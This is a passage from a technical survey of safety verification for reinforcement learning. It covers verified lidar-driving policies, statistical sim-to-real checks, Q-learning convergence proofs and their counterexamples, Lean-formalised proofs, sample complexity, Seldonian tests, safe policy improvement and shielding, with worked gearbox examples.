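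They trained 16 networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The property to prove was that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which takes it around one corner. The verifier, Verisig, proved this for 10 of the 12 networks with 21 rays. For one of the two networks with 41 rays, it completed 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting range, at an average of 3.3 hours each. It could not prove the property for either of the two networks with 61 rays. The full scan has 1,081 rays. More rays make verification much harder because a small uncertainty about the car's position can mean that several rays could each hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow every combination. The network itself accounted for about 10% of the verification time.

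Ivanov and colleagues then tested each 21-ray network in the real corridor, running it ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A reflected ray doesn't return to the sensor, so the wall appears to be missing.

| Networks with 21 rays | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (4 networks) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
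| DDPG, not proved (2 networks) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| TD3, proved (6 networks) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered, but the table only partly supports this. The networks with a proof drove safely in 90% of those runs, and the two without one in 95%. The covered runs do show that the model was good in that setting, since lidar faults caused the remaining crashes. With the surfaces uncovered, one network that Verisig had proved safe crashed in all ten runs.

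A bounded disturbance would not necessarily have helped. More than 90% of the rays that returned normally were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction, so engineers might have chosen a limit of about that size, but a missing ray can be wrong by metres. Once Ivanov and colleagues knew about the fault, they could reproduce it in simulation by dropping five rays near the corner. With those rays missing, one of the proved networks drove safely in only 24% of simulated runs. They could not train a network that coped with the fault.

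### Recent tests on hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between training a policy and testing it in repeated simulator runs. They train the policy for a small region of starting states, then run it from random states in that region. If it fails, they add the failures to the training scenarios, retrain and restart the count of test runs. If it passes, they enlarge the region. Restarting the count keeps the test independent of the training, but each new attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.

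A policy passes if it has no failures in about 460 runs, which by the formula above is enough to claim, at 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most 1%. For a drone with four rotors, the final region was 224 times as large as the region where a linear controller could be proved stable. Four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning methods all failed the check, with failure rates between 5% and 48% even on the smaller region.

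When a powerful fan blew at the real drone, the linear controller failed, while the neural policies completed the course. The linear controller's proof applied to a linear approximation of the drone, and Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the difference between that approximation and the real drone. In this case, a 1% statistical claim about a more realistic simulator was a better guide to real performance than a mathematical proof about a simpler model.

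Policies that had passed only on the initial small region did worse. Both drone policies of this kind failed in a second, more detailed simulator. When balancing a pole on a cart, the policy trained with noise succeeded, but the one trained without noise failed. Curcio and colleagues therefore propose using the size of the verified region to measure readiness for deployment. But the policies with larger regions had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

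## Convergence proofs and the data they assume

The checks so far all concerned a policy that training had already produced. R7, the requirement that learning converges, concerns the algorithm that produces the policy, and engineers can prove it before they have collected any data. A *data-independent property* has the form

$$\text{for every data sequence } D \text{ that meets the conditions } C,\ \text{the algorithm run on } D \text{ has property } \Phi.$$

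A convergence proof covers a fixed learning algorithm on varying data, whereas a single-action rule covers a fixed policy in every state in a set. When the data are random, the convergence claim usually holds *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1.

Van Wesel and Goodloe write that convergence proofs consider arbitrary data, but their table of assumptions lists convergence as a property that depends on the data the algorithm sees. These statements are compatible only if "arbitrary" means "any data that meet the conditions $C$", so an engineer who relies on the proof has to know what $C$ contains.

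### Why exact updates converge

Q-learning moves one table entry at a time towards a target built from a single observed step. The proof starts with an easier procedure that knows the environment model and updates every entry at once. It replaces the table $q$ with $Tq$, where

$$(Tq)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

$T$ is the *Bellman optimality operator*. Its sum averages over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities $p$. The table $q^*$ of highest achievable values is the only one that $T$ leaves unchanged. Each application of $T$, or *sweep*, brings any other table closer to $q^*$:

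1. Suppose two tables differ by at most $d$ in every entry.
2. In each state, their highest entries also differ by at most $d$. If the highest entry in one table is 7, the same action has at least $7-d$ in the other.
3. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference.
4. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, and the discount factor multiplies the rest by $\gamma$. The new tables therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$.

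An operator with this property is a *contraction*. Taking $q^*$ as one of the two tables shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a starting error of 10, the error after $n$ sweeps is at most $10 \times 0.9^n$. This bound is 0.0106 after 65 sweeps and 0.0096 after 66, so 66 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound first falls below 0.01 after 688 sweeps.

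An example of the worst case is a car that can only stay in top gear and earns a reward of 1 per step. The true value of being in top gear is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Starting from 0, the estimate rises to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on with each sweep, reaching 9.99 after 66 sweeps.

The policy can become optimal before the values are exact. If the true value of the best action in every state exceeds the others by more than 0.02, a table with all errors below 0.01 still gives that action the highest value.

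### From exact updates to noisy samples

Q-learning doesn't know $p$. It observes one next state and uses that in place of the average. We can write its update as

$$q_{t+1}(s,a) = q_t(s,a) + \alpha_t\bigl[(Tq_t)(s,a) - q_t(s,a) + \text{noise}_t\bigr].$$

The noise is the difference between the observed target and its average. Given everything that happened before, its mean is zero, so the errors tend to cancel over many updates. Whether they cancel completely depends on the step sizes $\alpha_t$. The standard requirement is the *Robbins–Monro condition*:

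$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022) explain in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* that the steps must shrink to zero, because otherwise the estimate keeps fluctuating. If the steps shrink too fast, however, the estimate may stop before it reaches the right value.

The top-gear example can show both failures. Suppose the reward is now 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the true value is still 10. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate never settles, and its standard deviation around 10 stays at about 0.7. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, so even without noise, an entry that starts at 0 would never rise above 1. Steps of $1/t$ meet the condition, but without noise this entry would need about $5 \times 10^{29}$ updates to come within 0.01 of the true value, so convergence does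 not guarantee useful speed.

### The conditions, and the one about data

The usual theorem for Q-learning with a table requires the following:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro condition.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

No finite dataset can meet the condition of infinite visits. The condition describes the process that generates the data, which is assumed never to stop. "Independent of data" therefore means that the result doesn't depend on which drives the gearbox recorded, though it still depends on how the engineers collected the data.

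The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the 330 first-gear states above 30 metres per second if training runs end at that speed. The condition also conflicts with R1, because a learner that tries every action must try downshifts in first gear. Freezing the policy resolves this conflict, provided the exploration took place where a broken gearbox did no harm.

The gearbox also breaks the first condition. Its reward for reaching 30 metres per second shrinks with the time taken, but the state does not include elapsed time. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards, depending on how long ago the run began. Adding elapsed time to the state would fix this but make the table larger.

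### Where the theorem stops

A table update changes only one entry. A neural network, or even a weighted sum of a few features, uses the same weights for different states, so an update for one state also changes the values of others, which the contraction argument doesn't allow for.

The simplest example has one weight $w$ and two states, A and B, whose estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so $w = 0$ gives the correct values. A always leads to B. From B, the system stays in B with probability 0.9, and otherwise the run ends. The learner uses *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy as Q-learning does, but without the maximum over actions.

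Suppose the learner fits the value of state A exactly to its target at each update. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.9 \times 2w$, so each update multiplies $w$ by 1.8. A weight of 1 grows to about 357 after ten updates. *TD Convergence* (2023) attributes the divergence to the shared feature, which causes an update at A to raise the target by more than it raises the value of A.

Updates at B pull the weight down again, so convergence depends on how the updates are split between A and B. According to the paper's formula, learning converges if fewer than 48.7% of the updates are at A. A run that follows the policy visits A once and B ten times on average, so A supplies 9% of the data and learning converges. If engineers instead sample the two states equally, the same algorithm with the same feature diverges.

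Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, introduced the best-known counterexample of this kind. It has seven states and eight weights. The policy to be evaluated always moves to state 7. The data come from a different policy, which makes them *off-policy*, and they include all seven states equally often. Every reward is zero. The values are

$$v_i = 2w_i + w_8 \ \text{ for states 1 to 6}, \qquad v_7 = w_7 + 2w_8.$$

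Again, setting all weights to zero gives the right answer. Usually, $w_7$ starts at 10 and the other weights start at 1, which gives states 1 to 6 a value of 3 and state 7 a value of 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for every state is $0.99 \times 12 = 11.88$, so the values of states 1 to 6 are 8.88 too low and the value of state 7 is 0.12 too high.

With $\alpha = 0.01$, each of the six low states raises $w_8$ by 0.0888, while state 7 lowers it by only 0.0024. The weight $w_8$ rises to 1.53. Because it counts twice in $v_7$, the next target is higher still. Repeating the calculation gives:

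| Sweeps | $w_1$ to $w_6$, each | $w_7$ | $w_8$ | Value of states 1 to 6 | Value of state 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 10.00 | 1.53 | 3.89 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 9.98 | 6.76 | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 49 | 8.87 | 143 | 241 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 192 million | −6.7 million | 563 million | 947 million | 1.12 billion |

This calculation uses exact averages, so noise does not cause the growth. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it, even if they meet the Robbins–Monro condition, because they still add up to infinity. Data from the evaluated policy would stop it, because that policy moves to state 7 and stays there. The target in state 7 is always 1% below the current value, so the value shrinks towards zero.

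Changing the algorithm can also prevent divergence. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reports 100 trials on Baird's example with a discount factor of 0.9. Ordinary TD learning diverged, but TDC, a version with a correction term, brought the error below 0.01 after 100,000 steps. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) reports convergence on the same example when the learner calculates its targets from an older copy of the weights and updates that copy only periodically. Deep Q-learning uses the same technique.

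Learning can diverge even without off-policy data. Fairbank and Alonso, in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, give examples where this happens even though the policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that learns about the policy it is following, has a guarantee weaker than convergence. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proves that its weights cannot grow without limit but may oscillate forever. This guarantee is not enough for R7. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* describes counterexamples in which a learner keeps switching between the best and the worst possible policy, even with unlimited training.

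The counterexamples rule out a general convergence guarantee for neural networks. A weighted sum of features is a very simple neural network, so a theorem that covered every network and every dataset would have to cover Baird's example. Convergence proofs therefore need extra conditions, such as layers so wide that the network behaves almost linearly during training. None of the theorems discussed here covers a deep Q-network of ordinary size that learns from stored experience, so engineers who train the gearbox policy this way cannot cite the Q-learning theorem for R7.

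### Machine-checked proofs

Convergence proofs are long, and reviewers miss mistakes in them. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists three documented cases:

- Degris and colleagues published a convergence result for an off-policy algorithm in 2012 and later issued an erratum, which according to Zhang shows that one major result was entirely wrong.
- Wan and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had given only a "pseudoproof" of their own main result.
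- The second version of a standard textbook by Borkar acknowledges and repairs a major gap in the first.

A *proof assistant*, such as Coq, Isabelle or Lean, is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) used Coq to check proofs that two algorithms converge: value iteration, the sweeps described above, and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Other groups did similar work in Isabelle. These algorithms are given the environment model and use no random samples, so Zhang classes them as dynamic programming rather than reinforcement learning.

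The next step was to handle noisy updates. In 2022, Vajjha and colleagues checked Dvoretzky's 1956 theorem, a general result about such updates that implies the Robbins–Monro result. Chevallier did the same in Isabelle in 2024 and thought a formal proof for Q-learning was very close. Zhang disagrees, because applying Dvoretzky's theorem to the usual form of Q-learning first requires a proof that the step sizes for each state-action pair add up to infinity. This is a more exact form of the infinite-visits condition, and it requires a formal theory of infinitely long random runs.

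Zhang built that theory in Lean 4 and completed the first machine-checked proofs that Q-learning and linear TD learning converge almost surely on data from a Markov chain. His assumptions are narrower than the usual textbook summary:

| | Q-learning with a table | Linear TD learning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Finite MDP, discount factor below 1 | The same |
| Policy that collects the data | Fixed | Fixed, and the same policy that is being evaluated |
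| Chain of visited pairs or states | Irreducible and aperiodic | Irreducible and aperiodic |
| Step size at time $t$ | $1/(t+2)^\nu$, with $2/3 < \nu < 1$ | The same |
| Further conditions | None | No feature is a combination of the others; the update uses the policy's average reward in each state |
| Limit | $q^*$ | The TD fixed point, which need not equal the true values |

The chain is *irreducible* if it can get from any point to any other, and *aperiodic* if its returns to a point are not restricted to multiples of some number above 1. In a finite chain, irreducibility makes every pair occur infinitely often with probability 1. Zhang thus replaces an assumption about infinite data with one about the environment and the policy. The range for $\nu$ comes from his method of proof, and pen-and-paper proofs also cover the case $\nu = 1$.

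The proof tracks a squared distance $z_n$ between the current estimate and its limit. It shows that, on average given the past,

$$z_{n+1} \text{ is at most } (1-T_n)\,z_n + C\,T_n^2,$$

where $T_n$ is proportional to the step size and $C$ is a constant. The first term shrinks the distance, and the second allows for noise. When the $T_n$ meet the Robbins–Monro condition, a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund gives $z_n \to 0$ almost surely. Successive samples from a drive depend on each other, so their noise does not average to zero at each step. Zhang deals with this by grouping the updates into blocks and treating each block as one larger update with a small leftover error.

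Zhang's theorem assumes a fixed policy, so it does not cover the gearbox, whose ε-greedy rule follows the current table and changes during training. The theorem would cover a learner that collected its data with a fixed rule, such as random shifts, if the table included only states that the car can keep returning to. Zhang expects that his framework will need major additions to handle changing policies, including those in policy gradient methods.

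### Language models as proof writers

Zhang knew no Lean when he started and finished the project in three months of part-time work. He used Gemini and ChatGPT to tutor him, search the library and prove small lemmas. He judged that "as of Nov 2025" a language model could not have done the work alone or with little help. He thought models were mostly good at proving statements that someone had already formalized, and could not yet reliably translate a theorem into a formal statement or design a framework that others could extend.

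That judgement is now out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, compared with roughly 10,000 for Zhang's project. According to Anthropic's technical account, humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's, the part of the work that Zhang had doubted most.

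Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents repeated the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. They started with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so the repeat is better evidence of how well agents prove statements and coordinate than of how well they formulate statements.

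Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project with more human direction. Over 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 43.1 million lines. The agents received an initial blueprint, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, including a problem in the argument for one important theorem. Similar projects could find the errors that Zhang suspects remain in reinforcement learning theory.

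People still have to read the statement that the computer proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. The same post examines 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, and finds about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. A proof can also rest on extra assumptions. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports a Lean-checked performance bound for a learning algorithm. The Lean code has no unfinished proofs, but it takes 12 facts about matrices as axioms. An engineer who cites Zhang's theorem also has to read its definitions and assumptions, and would then notice the fixed policy.

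### The algorithm and its code

A convergence proof is about a mathematical procedure, not the program that the gearbox runs. Van Wesel and Goodloe say that proving properties of algorithms is not software verification in the traditional sense. If a programmer writes $\max_{a'} Q(s,a')$ instead of $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the program implements a different algorithm, and the proof does not apply to it.

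Even a faithful program differs from the mathematics because its numbers have limited precision. For the top-gear car with a constant reward of 1 and Zhang's step sizes with $\nu = 0.9$, the entry converges to 10 in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about a millionth apart, and an update of less than half that distance leaves the entry unchanged. The entry therefore stops moving after roughly 500,000 steps, at about 9.35.

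Real programs also have to stop at some point, and the version of value iteration in the CertRL paper stops when no entry changes by more than a chosen threshold. The remaining error can be larger than that threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the exact sweeps for the top-gear car end after 45 rounds, when the error is still 0.087.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that engineers can prove a property of one object and deploy another, typically because of file format conversion, rounding, or arrays with the wrong shape. Their framework defines networks, MDPs and Bellman operators in Lean and uses the same definitions for proof and execution. For supported networks, they prove that the program calculates gradients correctly, provided that the derivative of each basic operation is correct. This rules out one class of training errors, but correct gradients do not guarantee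 that learning converges. The proof does not cover code that runs on graphics processors, which the framework explicitly marks as a component users have to trust.

### Highest reward and safety

Vajjha and colleagues call convergence to a policy with the highest expected reward the "primary correctness property" of a reinforcement learning algorithm. An algorithm with this property can still learn an unsafe policy. Suppose that a late downshift gains 0.2 in value but breaks the gearbox one time in 1,000, for a penalty of 100. The expected loss is 0.1, so the best policy downshifts late, and a learner that converges will learn to do so. The best policy would avoid the late downshift only if the penalty were above 200. If breaking the gearbox this way means exceeding 6,000 rpm, the risk in that one shift is already 100 times the limit of $10^{-5}$ in R3.

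Convergence may not even guarantee that the policy satisfies R1. If the training simulator ignores a downshift in first gear, "down" and "stay" lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Their entries converge to the same number, so the policy picks whichever action has the slightly higher entry when training stops. The learner could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still produce a table that breaks R1 in hundreds of states.

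## Guarantees from a finite amount of data

Proving that a learner converges in the limit doesn't bound the error of a gearbox that trained for a week. R8 therefore requires a bound on the rate of convergence. Two learners can both satisfy R7 and still converge at very different rates. In the earlier top-gear example, where the true value is 10, a learner with step sizes of $1/t$ needs about $5 \times 10^{29}$ updates to come within 0.01, which is too many to finish in practice. A learner with step sizes of $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$, which also meet the Robbins–Monro condition, has an error of $10/(1+0.1n)$ after $n$ updates, so it needs only about 10,000.

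### How many samples Q-learning needs

The *sample complexity* of an algorithm is the number of samples that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how it grows for Q-learning with a table of $S$ states and $A$ actions:

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to every useful value of $\varepsilon$ and compares it with model-based methods, which first estimate the transition probabilities and then calculate a policy from them. The formula for the best of these methods has only a factor of $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator.

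The larger gearbox table has 3,355 × 3 = 10,065 pairs of state and action. The times below assume one sample per second.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Error $\varepsilon$ | Q-learning | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 100 million (3.2 years) | 10 million (116 days) |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 billion (319 years) | 1 billion (32 years) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1 trillion (32,000 years) | 10 billion (319 years) |

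Q-learning does worse because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 6 in three cases out of four and 4 in the other, so it averages 5.5. Li and colleagues constructed a four-state problem in which this overestimation makes the fourth power unavoidable for the usual step sizes.

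These figures show how the amount of data needed scales, but not how much training would actually take. The theorem's logarithmic factors would multiply the 10 billion by about 40 million, even if its unspecified constant were 1. But the theorem covers the worst possible environment, and a real gearbox may be much easier to learn. An engineer can still use the formula to compare designs. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same error takes 10,000 times as much.

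The policy's loss can also be larger than the error in the table. If every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the action with the highest entry can be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Over all steps, these losses add up to at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 out of a possible 10 for the second row of the table.

### When the data come from driving

A real car cannot jump to any state on demand. For data from one long drive, the number of pairs $SA$ in the formula becomes $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest pair. If the rarest pair occurs once in 10 million steps, the 319 years in the table become about 317,000 years.

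The drive must also last long enough to reach every pair from any starting point. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) proves a bound that adds the time this takes to the first term, whereas earlier bounds multiplied a similar quantity by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The paper also gives a practical way to choose the step size. The learner spends the first half of the drive only counting visits, uses the lowest count to set a constant step size, and learns from the second half.

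Engineers can use this rule without knowing $\mu_{\min}$, but they still need it to calculate when the error will fall below $\varepsilon$. They can therefore prove the formula for R8 before they have any data, but they need facts about the car and its roads to calculate its value. Peng's convergence theorem, like Zhang's, assumes that the policy stays fixed during data collection, so it does not cover the gearbox.

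For a system that learns in use, another measure is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Over $K$ runs with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, it is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(V^*(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $s_k$ is the starting state of run $k$. A typical bound grows like $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for runs of $H$ steps. The total keeps rising, but the average loss per run shrinks like $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$. Chen and colleagues show how to get a single policy from such a learner: pick one of the $K$ policies at random. With 40 one-second steps per run, an average loss of 1 takes about 640 million runs, or some 800 years of driving.

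Both measures concern reward rather than safety. Engineers who care about a particular harm can bound that harm directly instead.

### Returning a policy only if it passes a test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

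Here $D$ is the training data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures harm minus the permitted limit. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$. The probability refers to the random draw of the data, and the condition must hold whatever distribution the data come from, so it is a data-independent property like convergence. The algorithm meets it as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
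2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split matters because a candidate chosen for low harm on some data will usually look safer on those data than it is.

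Suppose each sample in the second part is an independent estimate, between 0 and 1, of the harm the candidate would do on one drive. The average is 0.02, the limit is 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

$$\text{average} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 samples this is 0.02 + 0.039 = 0.059, so the algorithm rejects the policy. With 2,000 samples it is 0.02 + 0.027 = 0.047, and the same policy passes.

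Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare harm. Even if no sample shows harm, it needs 600 samples to establish a limit of 0.05, whereas the earlier formula for clean test runs needs 59. For the gearbox's limit of $10^{-5}$, Hoeffding's inequality needs 15 billion samples and the earlier formula needs 300,000.

Student's t-test needs less data but assumes that the average follows a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. Suppose harm either happens or doesn't, and the second part has 100 samples. The t-test then accepts a policy if at most two of the drives are harmful. A policy whose true rate of harm is just over 5% has a 12% chance of passing, more than double the promised 5%. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, defends the compromise by arguing that strict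 versions tend to need too much data to be practical.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the data usually come from an older policy. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to recorded runs that the candidate would be more likely to produce than the old policy. If the old policy chose each recorded action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.9, each step multiplies the weight by 1.8, so the weight reaches 357 after ten steps. The harm estimates then range from 0 to 357 instead of 0 to 1, and Hoeffding's bound needs about 127,000 times as many samples for the same precision. The method therefore suits short runs and candidates that resemble the old policy.

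### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on three kinds of problem. The first was to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, while the Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 with about 95% probability. The second was to predict which students would have a grade average above 3.0. This was tested under five definitions of fairness, and across 250 trials only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five.

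The reinforcement learning experiment used a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated the insulin dose before each meal, and each sample covered one day. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm could replace the initial policy only if the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its reward function penalised it. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

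The absence of failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the failure probability in that simulator is below about 1.5%. However, the constraint only compared average harm with that of the existing treatment, so a new policy could pass while causing rarer but more severe episodes.

### Improving on a policy already in use

*Safe policy improvement* uses the same comparison for reward. The new policy $\pi_I$ must do almost as well as the current one, $\pi_B$, or better:

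$$\Pr\bigl(V^{\pi_I} \ge V^{\pi_B} - \zeta\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

SPIBB, a well-known algorithm for this problem, departs from the current policy only where it has enough data. Suppose the current gearbox policy visited a state 1,000 times and shifted down 10 times, stayed in gear 690 times and shifted up 300 times. If the minimum count is 100, SPIBB keeps the probability of a downshift at 1% and gives the other 99% to whichever of "stay" and "up" has the higher estimated value. If the gearbox is in first gear in that state, the new policy still breaks R1. SPIBB protects the engineer against ending up with a worse policy, but it also preserves faults that rarely appear in the data.

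The formal guarantee requires a high minimum count. According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), users typically treat the count as a tuning parameter instead, so the stated probability may no longer hold. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the amount of data needed by using known relations between transition probabilities.

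Other recent work changes what the test covers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian steps to language models. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on recorded data, then cautiously adjusts only a few of its parameters during operation, with a high-probability safety guarantee for each adjustment.

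Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, test the training data instead of the policy. Their method learns from comparisons of short clips which states look safer, scores whole recorded runs, and keeps those above a threshold. It then uses labels on 200 randomly chosen runs to test whether at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, with an error probability of 10%. Policies trained to imitate the selected runs stayed within their safety budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks. The method certified the data for only four of the 15 tasks, and the policies for all four stayed within budget. However, the certificate does not cover the policy, and a limit of 25% unsafe runs seems too lenient for data used to train a self-driving car.

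### Where the guarantee can fail

The samples have to be independent. If 2,000 samples come from 20 drives of 100 samples each, and the samples within each drive are nearly identical, the data are only about as informative as 20 independent samples, and the bound rises from 0.047 to 0.29. Counting each drive as one sample, as Thomas and colleagues do with days, removes the dependence within drives but leaves only 20 samples.

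Repeated tests are easier to handle. An engineer who tests 20 unsafe policies, each on fresh data, has up to a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the 20 candidates are fixed in advance, dividing $\delta$ by 20 restores the guarantee, even on shared data. This exactly doubles the data needed in the worked example, so 2,000 samples again give 0.059. *SNPL* (2025) first narrows down the candidates, corrects its bounds for that choice, and returns the current policy if none passes. Its guarantee is exact only as the data grow without limit. Haroon and Fleming avoid the division by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

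A learner that updates itself repeatedly faces the same problem. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) shows that the probability of any violation over $H$ updates with $q$ constraints is at most $2qH\delta$. With one constraint and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound reaches 100% after ten updates. Keeping it at 5% over 1,000 updates requires $\delta = 0.000025$, and therefore more data for each update.

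The guarantee holds "whatever the distribution" of the data, but only if the policy then operates under that same distribution. For example, testing a policy on flat roads gives no guarantee about its behavior on mountain roads, whatever the choice of $\delta$.

The most practical complaint is that an algorithm may return "no solution found" too often, since one that always did so would satisfy the definition. The usual reply is that this is the correct output when the data are too weak, and that the current policy can stay in place meanwhile. That works for insulin doses but not for a new product with no current policy. How often an algorithm returns no solution also matters because the guarantee limits the probability of returning an unsafe policy, not the probability that a returned policy is unsafe. If an algorithm returns a policy in only one case in 20, a $\delta$ of 0.05 allows all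 of those policies to be unsafe. Engineers should therefore check how often the algorithm returns no solution before they rely on $\delta$.

### Filtering actions instead of testing policies

The earlier filter that removes "shift down" in first gear is a simple *shield*. A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on what the learner has learned, so it can also cover random exploration during training. The first-gear shield needs only the current gear. But unlike the Seldonian test, a shield against a dangerous result, such as excessive engine speed, needs a correct model of every part of the environment that affects safety.

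*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure for simulated grid worlds. A program generates a PRISM model of the environment, calculates the risk of each action in each state, and gives the learner a list of permitted actions at every step. The experiments used risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, and a limit of zero against an adversary that might make any move.

In the three-state gearbox model, a shield with a risk limit of 0.01 for the next step blocks "stay" at high revolutions (risk 0.2) and permits "up" (risk 0.001), regardless of the policy. If a worn clutch makes one upshift in 20 fail, the shield still permits "up", even though the risk is now five times the limit. A Seldonian test could detect the fault, but only if the data include drives with the worn clutch.

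A limit on each step still lets the risk add up over a whole drive, as it did for R3. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses temporal logic to set a limit on the policy's entire behaviour, and allows for a set of possible transition probabilities. It proves that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for the worst probabilities in the set. When the set is estimated from a finite number of samples, the guarantee holds only with the confidence of those estimates.

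Computing a shield runs into the same state explosion as model checking. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into smaller connected parts and computes their shields in parallel.

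## Testing whether training data fit the learner's assumptions

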